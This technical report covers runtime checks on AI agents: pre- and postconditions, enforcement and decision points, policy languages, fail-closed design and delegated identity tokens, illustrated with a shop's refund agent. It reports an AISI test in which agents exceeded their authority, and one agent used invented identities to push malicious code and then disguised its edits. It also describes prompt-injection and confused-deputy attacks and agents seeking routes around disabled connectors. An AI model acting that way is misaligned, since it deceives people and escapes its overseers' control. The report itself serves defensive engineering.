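# Runtime invariants for enterprise AI agents: preconditions, execution constraints and postconditions

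## What a runtime invariant is and why agents need one

A runtime invariant is a condition that software checks while an AI agent works and that the agent cannot waive. An agent here is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. Companies use agents to issue refunds, edit customer records and send mail, which are all hard to undo.

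Runtime invariants include three kinds of condition. A precondition must hold before an action may start. An execution invariant must stay true throughout a run, whatever sequence of actions the agent takes. A postcondition must hold once an action has finished, for both the resulting state and the record of it. Programmers traditionally call only the second kind an invariant, but this report uses the term for all three. Each is an assertion, a statement that software can evaluate as true, false or undecided from data it reads itself rather than from what the model reports.

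### The loop, and whose authority it runs on

The programmer Simon Willison uses "agent" to mean a language model that uses tools in a bounded loop to achieve goals. There is a gap in that loop where a check can go.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes how a model uses tools. The application sends the model a message and a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the arguments it takes. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. In Anthropic's words, the model "never runs anything on its own." The application's code reads the arguments, runs the database query or makes the payment, and sends the output back with the conversation so far. The model then returns another tool call or stops.

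So ordinary software sits between the model's request and the action, and can block the action. The exceptions are web search and a few other tools that Anthropic's servers run themselves, usually passing the result to the model before the application sees anything. A check inside the application comes too late for those tools.

Anthropic also distinguishes agents from workflows, in which code fixes the path in advance and the model only fills in the steps. If a workflow issues a refund at step four, its developer can put a check before that step. An agent chooses its own steps as it runs, so the developer can't know in advance when it will issue a refund and has to put the check on the refund tool itself.

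An agent's power to act comes from its principal, the person or organisation that delegates some authority to it and on whose behalf it acts. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose linking specific users to the agents that act for them, so that a person remains accountable for what the automation does. They also raise, but leave open, the hard question of how an organisation can give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict which actions the task will require.

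The running example is a support representative at an online shop whose agent handles refunds for her. The agent has three tools: look_up_order, issue_refund and send_email. The shop's rules allow it to refund at most $200 at a time without approval, at most $500 to any one customer in 30 days, and at most $1,000 a day for the representative, counted across all the agents acting for her. If the payment system behind issue_refund would accept a request for $5,000, the agent can refund far more than anyone has authorised, so something other than the payment system has to enforce these limits.

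### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, encountered the same mismatch in July 2026, with higher stakes. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

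In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

No agent broke out of its sandbox, the isolated environment that separates a test from AISI's other systems. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, but nobody had authorised them to use it on strangers. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, in which the agent uses capabilities it already has to go far beyond its task. He contrasts it with a containment failure, in which the agent defeats the controls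 meant to confine it, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A stronger sandbox helps prevent containment failures but does little about authority failures, because the agent is using access it was deliberately given. The refund agent always has such access, since it cannot do its job without issue_refund.

The test can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in customer support, because the cases cluster in a few connected behaviours, mostly one sustained effort by one agent. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, but in some others it broke the rules even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. AISI also cannot yet tell whether or when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. Still, a hard task and broad access were enough to produce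 deception that nobody had asked for.

### Assertions in ordinary programs

The idea of attaching checkable statements to a program is much older than agents. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, starts the story with a paper by Alan Turing in 1949 and continues it through Robert Floyd in 1967 to Tony Hoare in 1969. Hoare's version is the one that stuck. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation that programmers now usually write as

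{P} Q {R}

where Q is a program and P and R are assertions. It means: if P is true before Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. P is the precondition and R the postcondition. There is a proviso, which is that Q does finish. If it hangs or crashes, the triple promises nothing about the result.

Bertrand Meyer built the same idea into a programming language, Eiffel, under the name Design by Contract. The language's tutorial, Eiffel's *ET*, uses a bank account. Cut down to its essentials, it looks like this:

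```
deposit(sum)
    require    sum >= 0
    ensure     balance = old balance + sum
invariant      balance = total of all deposits
```

The `require` line is the precondition, which the caller must satisfy. The `ensure` line is the postcondition, which the deposit routine must guarantee in return (`old balance` is the balance when the routine began). The `invariant` applies to the whole account. It must be true whenever a public routine starts and when it ends, but it may be briefly false in between, when the routine has added the deposit to the list but has not yet updated the balance.

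Hoare also gave a rule for loops, and it carries over to agents surprisingly well:

if {P and B} S {P}, then {P} while B do S {P and not B}

Here B is the condition for repeating the loop and S is the body of the loop. If a single pass through S never turns P from true to false, then P is still true after any number of passes. An agent is also a loop, where B is "the model has output a tool call" and S is "run the tool". P could be "this customer has received no more than $500 in refunds over the past 30 days". If no single tool call can make P false, then P still holds at the end of the run, however many calls the agent made, and nobody had to predict their order.

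Software can keep P true by refusing any refund that would break it. Suppose the agent tries to issue three $180 refunds to the same customer. Each is under the $200 limit, but the third would bring the total to $540 and break P, so the software refuses it.

The argument holds only if nothing else changes the total in the meantime, and Hoare lists parallel execution among the things his axioms do not cover. The $1,000 daily limit applies across several agents that may all be issuing refunds at once, so the loop rule is not enough to show that the total stays within the limit.

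### When the caller is a language model

Design by Contract assumes that the caller is other code, written by a programmer who can fix it. Eiffel's tutorial therefore treats a broken precondition as a bug in the caller, and says a routine should never test its own precondition because satisfying it is the caller's job. The tutorial adds that, since a correct program never violates its contracts, developers can usually switch the checks off in the released version or keep only the preconditions.

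All of that advice becomes bad advice when the caller is a language model. The model draws its output from a probability distribution, so the same request can lead to different tool calls. When a tool call is for the wrong refund, developers have no line of code to correct. The model's input also includes outside text, such as a customer's email with an instruction to refund everything. Hoare assumed that one can, in principle, deduce every consequence of running a program from its text, but nobody can do that with a large model's weights. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, warns of agents that unpredictably probe and pursue multiple paths to their goals.

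The Eiffel tutorial rules this case out because its contracts govern dealings between two software modules. For bad input from a human, the programmer is supposed to write an ordinary test and leave it in. A model that issues refunds is much more like the human in this respect, so its output should be tested the same way.

Hoare's triple was meant to be proved once, before the program ran. For an agent, software applies the triple at every call by testing P, running the action only if P holds, and then testing R. This software has to sit outside the model, since otherwise a model that might be wrong would be checking itself. It also needs a fixed response to a failed test (to block, pause or escalate before the action, or to revert, contain or log after it), because the run is live and there may be no programmer around to read an error message.

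What should such an outside check be like? Security engineers answered this half a century ago, for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed that a user with legitimate access might be malicious and might run any program at all. His answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. Anderson set three requirements:

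- The mechanism must be tamper-proof. If someone can alter it, its verdicts are worth nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs get to skip it, they become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamper-proof and open to full analysis.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody knows whether it works in every case.

Anderson showed how a real system breaks the "always invoked" requirement. A Honeywell machine of the time confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended that check while most of the operating system ran, even when the operating system was working on a user's behalf. The operating system could not itself serve as the monitor, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyse in full.

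The refund agent must not hold the payment provider's key, because it could then pay without passing the check. The limits and running totals must be stored where the agent cannot change them. The rule itself should be a few lines of code that a person can read. A second language model that grades the agent's tool calls may well catch things that simple rules miss, but it is too large to meet the size requirement.

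Anderson's 1972 monitor does not fit agents perfectly. It checks who is requesting access, to what, and of which kind. That is enough to decide whether an agent may call issue_refund, but not whether a customer may have another $180 today, which depends on what has already happened. A monitor for agents therefore has to store a history, which makes it larger and gives an attacker one more thing to tamper with.

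### Why not train the model, or tell it, or filter it?

People do all three, and they should. None of them does the same job as a check at the moment of action.

Training changes how likely a model is to request a given tool call. AISI relied on that training and did not tell its agents to avoid social engineering or stay off the open internet, because it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. AISI could have put them in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. That might have worked, but the test cannot show that either way. An instruction is more text for the model to weigh against everything else it reads, and if the model weighs it wrongly, nothing stops the tool call.

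Content filters are slightly different because they can block a request. (AISI had switched them off, so its test is no evidence against them.) But a filter that reads only the text can miss a request that breaks a rule. For example, a request to refund $180 on an order contains nothing objectionable, and whether it breaks a rule depends on the ledger, which the filter doesn't have access to.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) argues that inference produces information, which people can ignore or revise, while execution changes the state of the world. Better alignment and prompts act before execution and cannot enforce a refusal at that point, and logs only record what has already happened. Fatmi works at the company behind the system he describes, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument does not depend on his product. AISI's experience with monitoring also fits the argument. The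 unsanctioned actions ran from 25 to 28 July, and a general security alert about traffic through the anonymity network Tor exposed them afterwards. AISI is now building monitoring that can flag or block an action as it happens.

Fatmi also deliberately leaves out whether the agent's intention was correct. The same limit applies to the refund agent. Suppose a customer falsely claims that her kettle arrived broken, and the agent believes her and refunds $150. The order exists, the amount is under every limit, and the ledger shows exactly one refund, so every assertion is true.

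## Where the checks sit and how a verdict is reached

Suppose a customer writes that her toaster arrived dented, and the refund agent's model responds with an `issue_refund` tool call for $180. No money has moved yet. If the shop has set up its checks properly, five things happen next.

1. Interception. The enforcement point, a component between the model's request and the tool, holds the call instead of running it.
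2. Assembly of the context. The enforcement point collects the facts that the rules need: the arguments of the call, which agent made it, which representative the agent acts for, and how much this customer has received in the past 30 days. It reads that total from the shop's ledger, not from the conversation.
3. Evaluation. The enforcement point sends these facts to the decision point, which tests the rules. The ledger shows two earlier refunds of $180, so a third would break the customer's $500 limit.
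4. Verdict. The decision point returns "deny", with a reason.
5. Enforcement. The enforcement point drops the call and gives the model the reason in place of a result, so that the agent can explain the refusal. If the verdict had been "allow", the enforcement point would have sent the payment request, using a key that the agent does not have.

The decision point holds all the refund rules but can't stop a payment itself. It sends its verdict to the enforcement point, which makes or blocks the payment. This split lets the shop change a rule in one place for all its agents, and test the rules on invented refunds without moving money. The drawback is that both parts have to work. If the enforcement point ignores a "deny", or pays a different amount from the one it submitted for checking, correct rules won't prevent a wrong refund.

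The enforcement point can be in the agent's own software, in a network gateway, or at the entrance to the service that does the work. A check inside the agent's software can use the whole conversation, but anything that bypasses that software also bypasses the check. A check at the service covers every caller, but often has little information beyond the request itself.

### AgentSpec: an event, a condition and a response

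Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, chose the agent's own software. They designed a small language for rules and connected it to LangChain, a popular framework for building agents. AgentSpec hooks into the function that runs each step of LangChain's loop, and can check before an action runs, after it returns a result, and when the agent finishes. Here is their rule for an agent that can transfer money:

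```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The `trigger` is the event that activates the rule, in this case an imminent transfer. The `check` line holds one or more predicates, which are functions that return true or false. The exclamation mark means "not", so the condition is true when the recipient is not a verified family member. If every condition is true, AgentSpec carries out the `enforce` line, which can stop the run, ask the user, run a predefined action, or have the model re-examine its plan. For the refund agent, the trigger would be `issue_refund` and the predicate might be `amount_over(200)`.

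The `check` line describes the bad case, which is the reverse of Hoare's precondition. If no rule fires, the action goes ahead, so a tool without a rule runs unchecked. Predicates also have no "undecided" value, so whoever writes `is_to_family_member` has to choose what it returns when the list of family members is unavailable.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. For an agent that writes and runs Python, they used 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, with handwritten rules for each category. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Acting as the user, the researchers then inspected the flagged programs and allowed 58 that they judged harmless.

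AgentSpec reports intercepting over 90% of unsafe code, but its counts, 333 out of 422, give 79%. In two categories, the agent wrote code without the bug it had been told to include, so there was no bug for the rules to catch. Excluding those categories gives 91%, which may be where the reported figure comes from. Most of the remaining misses were side-channel vulnerabilities (code that leaks secrets indirectly, for example through its timing), where the rules flagged only 3 of 25 programs.

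The other two agents controlled a robotic arm and a self-driving car. With rules, the arm carried out none of the dangerous tasks in any of the ten categories, compared with as many as 79% in a category without them. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The car obeyed the traffic rules in every run of eight scenarios in which it had previously broken them or got stuck.

These are good results, but Wang and colleagues wrote the code agent's rules from the dataset's descriptions of the risks. The experiment therefore shows that simple rules can stop dangers somebody has already described, but it is much weaker evidence that they can stop dangers nobody has thought of. When OpenAI's model o1 wrote the rules, they flagged 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. One of its rules for the arm banned all pouring, which would also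 block harmless tasks such as watering plants.

The checks took little time compared with a whole run. Loading a rule took about 1.4 milliseconds, and evaluating the predicates took 2.8 milliseconds for the code agent and 1.1 for the arm. Whole runs averaged 25.4 and 9.8 seconds, respectively. Those figures leave out the wait for a person to answer or for a model to re-examine its plan, either of which can take far longer than the check.

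### Two standards with the same initials

A rule written for one framework's hooks does not automatically work in another. Microsoft wants to fix this with its Agent Control Specification, an open format in which a company writes one file, the manifest, that lists which policy to evaluate at which moment. It defines eight interception points:

| Interception point | What a policy can inspect | What the shop might check |
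|---|---|---|
| agent_startup | Configuration, before the run begins | Is issue_refund connected to the live payment system? |
| input | The incoming request | Does the email contain a card number? |
| pre_model_call | Everything about to go to the model | Are other customers' records in there? |
| post_model_call | The model's response, before anything acts on it | Does it request a tool that the agent lacks? |
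| pre_tool_call | The tool's name and arguments | Is the refund within the limits? |
| post_tool_call | The tool's result, before the model receives it | Does the result match the request? |
| output | The final reply | Does it promise a refund that the ledger doesn't show? |
| agent_shutdown | The end of the session | Is the log complete? |

Microsoft's example is an email agent that must not write to outside addresses. The agent's manifest attaches a single policy to pre_tool_call. A Python program and a JavaScript program running in Node both load this manifest and submit the same email to an outside address, and both get "deny".

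The possible verdicts are allow, warn, deny and escalate. Microsoft's open-source implementation, described in the Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, adds a fifth, transform, which changes the value under evaluation, for instance by blanking out a card number, and lets the changed version continue. In this implementation, the host (the application that runs the agent) is the enforcement point, and the core that evaluates policies is the decision point.

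The core is stateless, meaning it keeps nothing between calls that could affect a later verdict. The host must therefore submit a complete snapshot every time, including any earlier tool calls and approvals that the policy needs. If the shop's host leaves out the customer's earlier refunds, the core cannot find them.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, objects to this kind of design. Agents need decisions that depend on session history, and Tallam calls packing that history into a stateless engine's input "a correctness and performance pathology". The performance problem seems minor for refunds, where the relevant history is a number or two. The correctness problem is more serious, because if the host submits a stale total, the core can allow a refund that should have failed, and nothing in the core will indicate an error.

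However, a stateless core is easier to test, because the same inputs always give the same verdict, and it holds no history for an attacker to alter. This fits Anderson's size requirement. But the host now holds the history, so it needs as much protection as the core. Who should keep the running totals, and how, is a separate question.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its software-security guidance, has a similarly named project, the *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*. It defines how agent platforms expose hooks for outside checks and how safety policies take effect through them. Like Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, it is meant to let a company carry its rules from one framework to another. The two differ mainly in emphasis. Microsoft's specification plugs into whatever hooks a framework already has and standardises what passes through them, while OWASP's standard is meant to get platforms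 to provide the hooks and to make agents inspectable and traceable in general. A platform could reasonably adopt both.

### Fixed rules or a model as judge

Neither a manifest nor a hook settles how the decision point decides. One option is a rule engine such as Open Policy Agent, whose rules are written in a language called Rego, or Amazon's Cedar. These engines are older than today's agents and answer one question at a time about structured data. As Microsoft points out, they have no notion of an agent's loop, so something else has to determine when to consult them and what to send. A Rego policy for the refund limits could look like this:

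```
default verdict := {"decision": "deny"}

verdict := {"decision": "allow"} if {
    amount := input.policy_target.value.amount
    amount > 0
    amount <= 200
    input.snapshot.refunded_30_days + amount <= 500
}
```

A person can read it in a minute. Given the same amount and the same total, it returns the same verdict every time, however persuasive the customer's email was. (The shop's real policy would return "escalate" for larger refunds, since a person may approve them, and would need a further line for the $1,000 daily limit.)

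The alternative is to have a second language model read the proposed call and judge it. Google offers this as semantic governance policies, which were still in preview in November 2026. As Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* explains, an administrator writes the rules in plain English. When the agent's model responds with a tool call, a gateway intercepts the response and sends the call, the rules and the chat history to a policy engine. A model in the engine checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules. If either check fails, the engine replaces the call with a denial message, so the agent never receives the call.

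*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) illustrates the check on the user's intent with Google's example of a finance team's agent that reads a planning document. Hidden text in the document tells the agent to delete drafts from a folder. The judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for one. A fixed rule for this would be difficult to write, because the agent has a legitimate tool for deleting drafts, and whether it should use the tool depends on what the user said in ordinary language.

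Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat, quoted by Pogorelec, writes that "because verdicts come from an LLM, which is probabilistic, they may vary." She recommends reviewing verdicts in a dry run, which logs them without blocking anything, before turning on enforcement. She also recommends using the policies alongside other controls. The judge decides from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies, so these must include any fact that a rule depends on. For example, it can't enforce the shop's 30-day limit unless something supplies the customer's total.

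Model-based judges can also be misled, as Uchibeke (2026) warns in *Before the Tool Call*.

Using a language model as the judge also adds cost. A sample log entry in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* shows the judge using 1,859 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, to allow one refund. Google Cloud's overview suggests a plain-English rule for refund tools: "Accept refund requests only where the amount is $80 or less." This seems like a poor use of a language model, because a rule engine can compare two numbers perfectly and almost for free.

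Another Google project does the same job with fixed rules. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes an open-source support agent and a customer who demands a $10,000 refund on a $149 order. The gateway that blocks the payment is called Semantic Gateway, but its checks are deterministic.

The rule engine should handle everything that software can calculate, and the model should handle questions of meaning, such as whether an action fits the request. Under the Agent Control Specification, a host can run a model first and pass its output to a Rego policy as evidence. The verdict is then deterministic only for a given set of evidence, since the model's output may differ from one run to the next. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes an assistant that combines a fast path of fixed rules with a model-based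 loop for vetting the code it runs. In any such combination, the model's output should be able to make a verdict stricter but never more lenient. If the ledger shows that a customer has reached her limit, a favorable model assessment of her email should not change the verdict.

### Calls that never reach the check

All of this assumes that every call goes through the enforcement point, a requirement that Anderson called "always invoked" and security engineers also call complete mediation. Uchibeke's Open Agent Passport, a specification for checking tool calls, guarantees that no call can bypass the check. Uchibeke is clear that this guarantee depends on the agent framework running the hook before each call, and nobody can prove from the rules themselves that it does.

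A configuration mistake can also leave requests unchecked. Google's gateway sends a request to the policy engine only if its web path matches a list in the configuration. If a developer switches the agent to a model provider with a different path and forgets to update the list, the gateway doesn't send those requests to the engine, and they get no verdict. Google's engine also does not evaluate streamed responses, which a model delivers piece by piece, so the agent gets either an error or no verdict. Administrators therefore need an alarm for missing verdicts as well as for denials.

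In other cases the agent has a second route to the same service. In Techzine's *Rubrik SAGE*, an executive at the data-security company Rubrik says that an agent can look for another way in when someone disables a connector. At the shop, no such route would work, because the agent doesn't hold the payment key.

A company that runs a service can close the routes around its checks for everyone. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) reports that from 1 February 2027, agents must reach Gmail, Drive and Google's other office services through either Google's command-line program or its servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. On the servers, Google checks each request against the organisation's permissions and data rules, and both channels require the user to confirm sensitive operations such as sending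 email. Conventional applications may keep using the older interfaces, so Google has to tell them apart from agents, and it requires outside agents to register under their own IDs for that purpose. An agent that used a conventional application's credentials could presumably still get in through the older interfaces.

Calls to a shell tool do reach the check, but they are hard to evaluate. A shell runs whatever commands the model writes, so one call can contain a script with dozens of actions, but the enforcement point receives only a tool name and a block of text. Rules can search that text for warning signs. AgentSpec's rules, for example, look for a program that fetches an unapproved web address and prints the contents. Wang and colleagues call this a sufficient first safeguard but concede that tracing how data moves through the program would be more accurate. Once the script starts another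 program, the application may no longer be able to monitor what happens, according to NVIDIA security guidance cited by Uchibeke.

The refund agent doesn't need a shell, so the easiest fix is not to give it one. Google's support agent does write small Python scripts to calculate deductions for returned goods, and it runs them in a sandbox with no network access and a five-second time limit. The rules don't need to cover what these scripts contain, because a script without network access can't pay anyone.

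### When the checker has no answer

A call can also reach the check without the facts the rules need. Suppose the ledger is slow and the host submits a snapshot without `refunded_30_days`. In Rego, a condition with a missing value is undefined rather than false, so the "allow" rule above does not apply and the default, "deny", stands. If the developer had instead made "allow" the default and written a "deny" rule for customers over $500, the refund would have gone through with the total missing. Both versions give the same verdicts when the data is complete, so ordinary testing might never reveal the difference.

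A system fails closed if it refuses an action when it cannot complete the check. The Open Agent Passport fails closed at each step of its algorithm, denying a call if the agent's credential is inactive or does not list the tool, if no policy exists for the tool, or if the call breaks any rule in the policy. Its refund policy, for example, requires an amount, a currency and a reason code. The Agent Control Specification also fails closed, returning "deny" after any failure inside its core.

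In a public contest, participants tried to talk a banking agent into unauthorised transfers. Uchibeke, who founded the company that runs the Open Agent Passport, reports that 173 of the system's 2,419 denials were for malformed or incomplete calls, and attributes them to attackers who deliberately sent bad requests. But 150 of them came at a level where the policy granted the agent no powers, so the system would have refused those calls anyway. The contest therefore gives little idea of how many of a shop's legitimate refunds would be refused for missing fields.

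The checker can also take too long. Uchibeke measured a median of 53 milliseconds per decision on the company's servers, with 95% of decisions finished within about 63 milliseconds and 99% within 77, not counting the trip across the network. If the shop gave up after 60 milliseconds and failed closed, it would refuse more than one legitimate call in 20. Waiting up to a second would avoid nearly all of those refusals and no customer would notice, but it wouldn't help if the checker were down.

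When a system fails closed, the agent can work only when the checker works too. If the payment system and the checker are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, refunds are available about 99.8% of the time, and the expected downtime in a 30-day month doubles from 43 minutes to 86. Tallam's architecture also fails closed, and spreads enforcement over network, identity, device and data controls. An action proceeds only if every applicable control confirms it. Four such controls at 99.9% each would add nearly three hours of downtime a month.

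For refunds, failing closed is worth the delay, because a customer can wait an hour and the representative can still issue an urgent refund herself. Failing open for the same hour would leave the agent with no limits and give an attacker who learned of it a reason to crash the checker. Failing closed is harder to justify when the delay itself does harm, for example if an agent's job is to block a stolen credit card.

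There are ways to limit the disruption when a checker fails closed. Because Microsoft's core is stateless, a company can run several copies and send a call to any of them. It can also load the core directly into the host program, which removes the network connection that might time out. But this puts the checker in the same program as the agent's loop, where anyone who takes over that program can alter it. The Open Agent Passport lets operators switch to failing open during development or migration, and its audit log records the override. The record matters because a forgotten override has no visible effect until the checker goes down and calls go through unchecked.

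## Identity preconditions: who is acting, for whom and with what authority

A refund rule that compares $180 with a limit assumes that the request came from the refund agent, that the agent was working for the representative at the time, and that she still had the right to issue refunds. Any of these assumptions can be false even when the amount is within the limit.

Before the payment goes out, the enforcement point needs seven facts:

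| Fact | For this refund | Where software can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Representative 41 | Her login to the staff system |
| Agent | The refund agent | The shop's register of agents |
| Running workload | The particular process making the call | A credential that the hosting platform gave that process |
| Task | Ticket 5530, a dented toaster | The ticketing system |
| Action | Refund $180 | The arguments of the tool call |
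| Resource | Order 8812 | The order database |
| Delegation chain | Representative, support application, refund agent, payment service | Signed tokens |

The agent and the running workload are separate entries because the shop may run 20 copies of the same agent. If someone breaks into one copy, the shop wants to cut off that copy and leave the other 19 working. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, also treats an agent's identity as a combination of facts, including its software components, running process and task.

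The model supplies only the proposed action, including the order number. Everything else should come from systems that the model can't write to.

### Why a valid login is not enough

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that party may carry it out. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, distinguishes them because they fail differently. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request.

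The classic example is the confused deputy, a program that uses its own power to do something for a party who had no right to ask for it. The refund agent is in this position because customers can't issue refunds but can write to an agent that can. Suppose a customer adds to her email, "Please also refund order 9127 to my card," but order 9127 belongs to someone else. The agent requests a $90 refund. The payment service correctly identifies the agent, which is allowed to issue refunds under $200, and pays. The refund needed another precondition, that the order belong to the customer who opened the ticket.

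Shared accounts cause a related problem. Suppose the shop's refund, stock and marketing agents all log in as "shop-bot", a service account (an account for software rather than a person). To let the refund agent pay customers, the shop has to give shop-bot the right to issue refunds, so the marketing agent can issue them too. The payment service also can't apply the $1,000 daily limit, because the login doesn't show which representative shop-bot is working for.

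Lending the agent a person's login is worse. Every later log then records the agent's actions as that person's, as Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) point out in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*. If the agent refunds the wrong customer, the representative whose login it used can't show that she didn't do it herself.

### Authority may narrow but never widen

Each time authority passes from one party to the next, it should stay the same or shrink. Security engineers call this attenuation. If S₀ is the set of actions that the principal may take and Sᵢ is the set allowed after i handoffs, the rule is

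Sᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Sᵢ

where ⊆ means "contains nothing that is not also in". Applied at every hop, the rule gives Sₙ ⊆ S₀, so the last party in the chain can never do anything that the representative couldn't, however long the chain is. For the toaster refund, the sets could be:

- S₀, the representative: look up any order, refund up to $200, email customers, change addresses
- S₁, the support application: look up any order, refund up to $200, email customers
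- S₂, the refund agent on ticket 5530: look up order 8812, refund up to $200 on it, email its buyer
- S₃, the request to the payment service: refund $180 on order 8812

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) requires a sub-agent's allowed actions to lie within both its parent's allowed actions and the original caller's authority. The control software checks this at each hop instead of trusting the delegating agent. The second condition is needed in case the parent has access that the caller lacks. For example, a coordinating agent might also work for the finance department and have access to payroll. Without the second condition, it could pass that access to a helper working for the support representative.

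Attenuation limits each action but not the total across actions. Ten agents that may each refund $200 can together refund $2,000, so limiting the total requires a separate check.

It also does not determine how large the first grant should be, a question that NIST's 2026 concept paper on agent identity leaves open. If S₁ is too broad, every later set can be too broad as well. The shop can limit the first grant to the order named in the ticket, but an instruction to an office assistant to "sort out the Berlin trip" provides no such natural limit. NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation also run an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which OpenAI lists among the efforts to adapt existing security frameworks to agents.

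### The refund as a token exchange

Each request has to carry the link between user and agent that NIST wants. Many companies already pass authority between programs with OAuth, a standard in which a program presents a token, usually a signed piece of data, to show what it may do. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can exchange one token for another that suits the next service. This standard is older than today's agents but fits them well.

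When the refund agent needs to reach the payment service, the software that runs it makes a request to the shop's authorisation server, which issues tokens. In simplified form:

```
grant_type     token-exchange
subject_token  (the representative's token)
actor_token    (the refund agent's token)
audience       payments
scope          refund.create
```

The server validates both tokens, applies the shop's policy and returns a new one. Decoded, it could contain:

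```
sub    representative-41
act    { sub: refund-agent }
aud    payments
scope  refund.create
exp    14:30
```

The `sub` field identifies the person on whose behalf the request is made, and `act` identifies the party acting for her. The payment service can then check whether the representative may issue refunds and whether the agent may do so for her, and it can record both identities in its log.

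Jones and colleagues call this delegation. They contrast it with impersonation, where the token identifies only the representative, so the payment service can't tell the agent from her. The standard allows both and makes `actor_token` optional. A developer who leaves it out may get an impersonation token, and because the refunds will still work, people may not notice until there is a dispute.

The standard does not enforce attenuation either. The server's operator decides whether the new token is narrower than the old one. Companies can also differ in how they record the chain. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing standards have the `act` field but no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types.

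### A token for one transaction

The token above still allows any refund on any order until 14:30. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, propose a much narrower kind for use inside a company's own systems. A token service issues a signed token that describes one transaction and lasts for minutes at most. Their example covers the purchase of 100 Microsoft shares and lasts six minutes. A refund version could look like this:

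```
txn     (a unique transaction number)
sub     representative-41
req_wl  agent-gateway
aud     shop-internal
scope   refund.create
tctx    { order: 8812, amount: 180, currency: USD }
exp     14:06
```

`req_wl` identifies the workload that requested the token, and `tctx` holds details that must not change as the token passes between services. If a compromised service changes the amount in a request from $180 to $1,800, the signature prevents it from altering the token to match. The payment service still has to compare the request with the token, because under the draft the receiving service makes the final decision.

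The shop should let only the enforcement point request such a token, and only after the decision point has returned "allow". If the agent could get one for any amount, the signature would only certify the agent's own choice. The token service must never grant more than the original token allowed, and it must reject a request if it can't determine what that token allowed.

The required fields don't include a separate one for the agent. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes adding an `actor` field for the agent and a `principal` field for the person or system that set it to work.

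Before issuing a token, the token service must verify that the request comes from the agent gateway, which it does through workload identity. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, the hosting platform checks properties that a process can't choose for itself, such as what it is and where it runs, and issues it a credential that expires within minutes. The process presents this credential when it opens a connection. Nobody has to register each copy by hand, which would be impractical for agents that exist for only one task. The receiving service must take the caller's identity from the connection, because an agent could put any name in the request's header. The Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is developing common methods for workload identity.

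Finally, the enforcement point has to request a decision from the decision point. AuthZEN, a working group of the OpenID Foundation, has standardised these requests. According to the vendor PlainID, a request has four parts (subject, action, resource and context), and the response is true or false. The shop could put the representative in the subject and the agent, ticket and amount in the context. True or false alone cannot express "escalate", so the shop would have to convey that some other way.

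These pieces are at very different stages:

| Piece | Question it helps answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | Who is acting for whom? | Published IETF standard |
| Transaction tokens | Which single transaction? | IETF draft; the working group has reached consensus and plans to submit it to the IETF's steering group in December 2026 |
| WIMSE | Which running process? | Drafts, as of July 2026 |
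| AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0 | May this go ahead? | Final since January 2026 |
| Raut's and McGuinness's additions | Which agent, in a consistent format? | Individual proposals, with expiry dates in November 2026 unless renewed |

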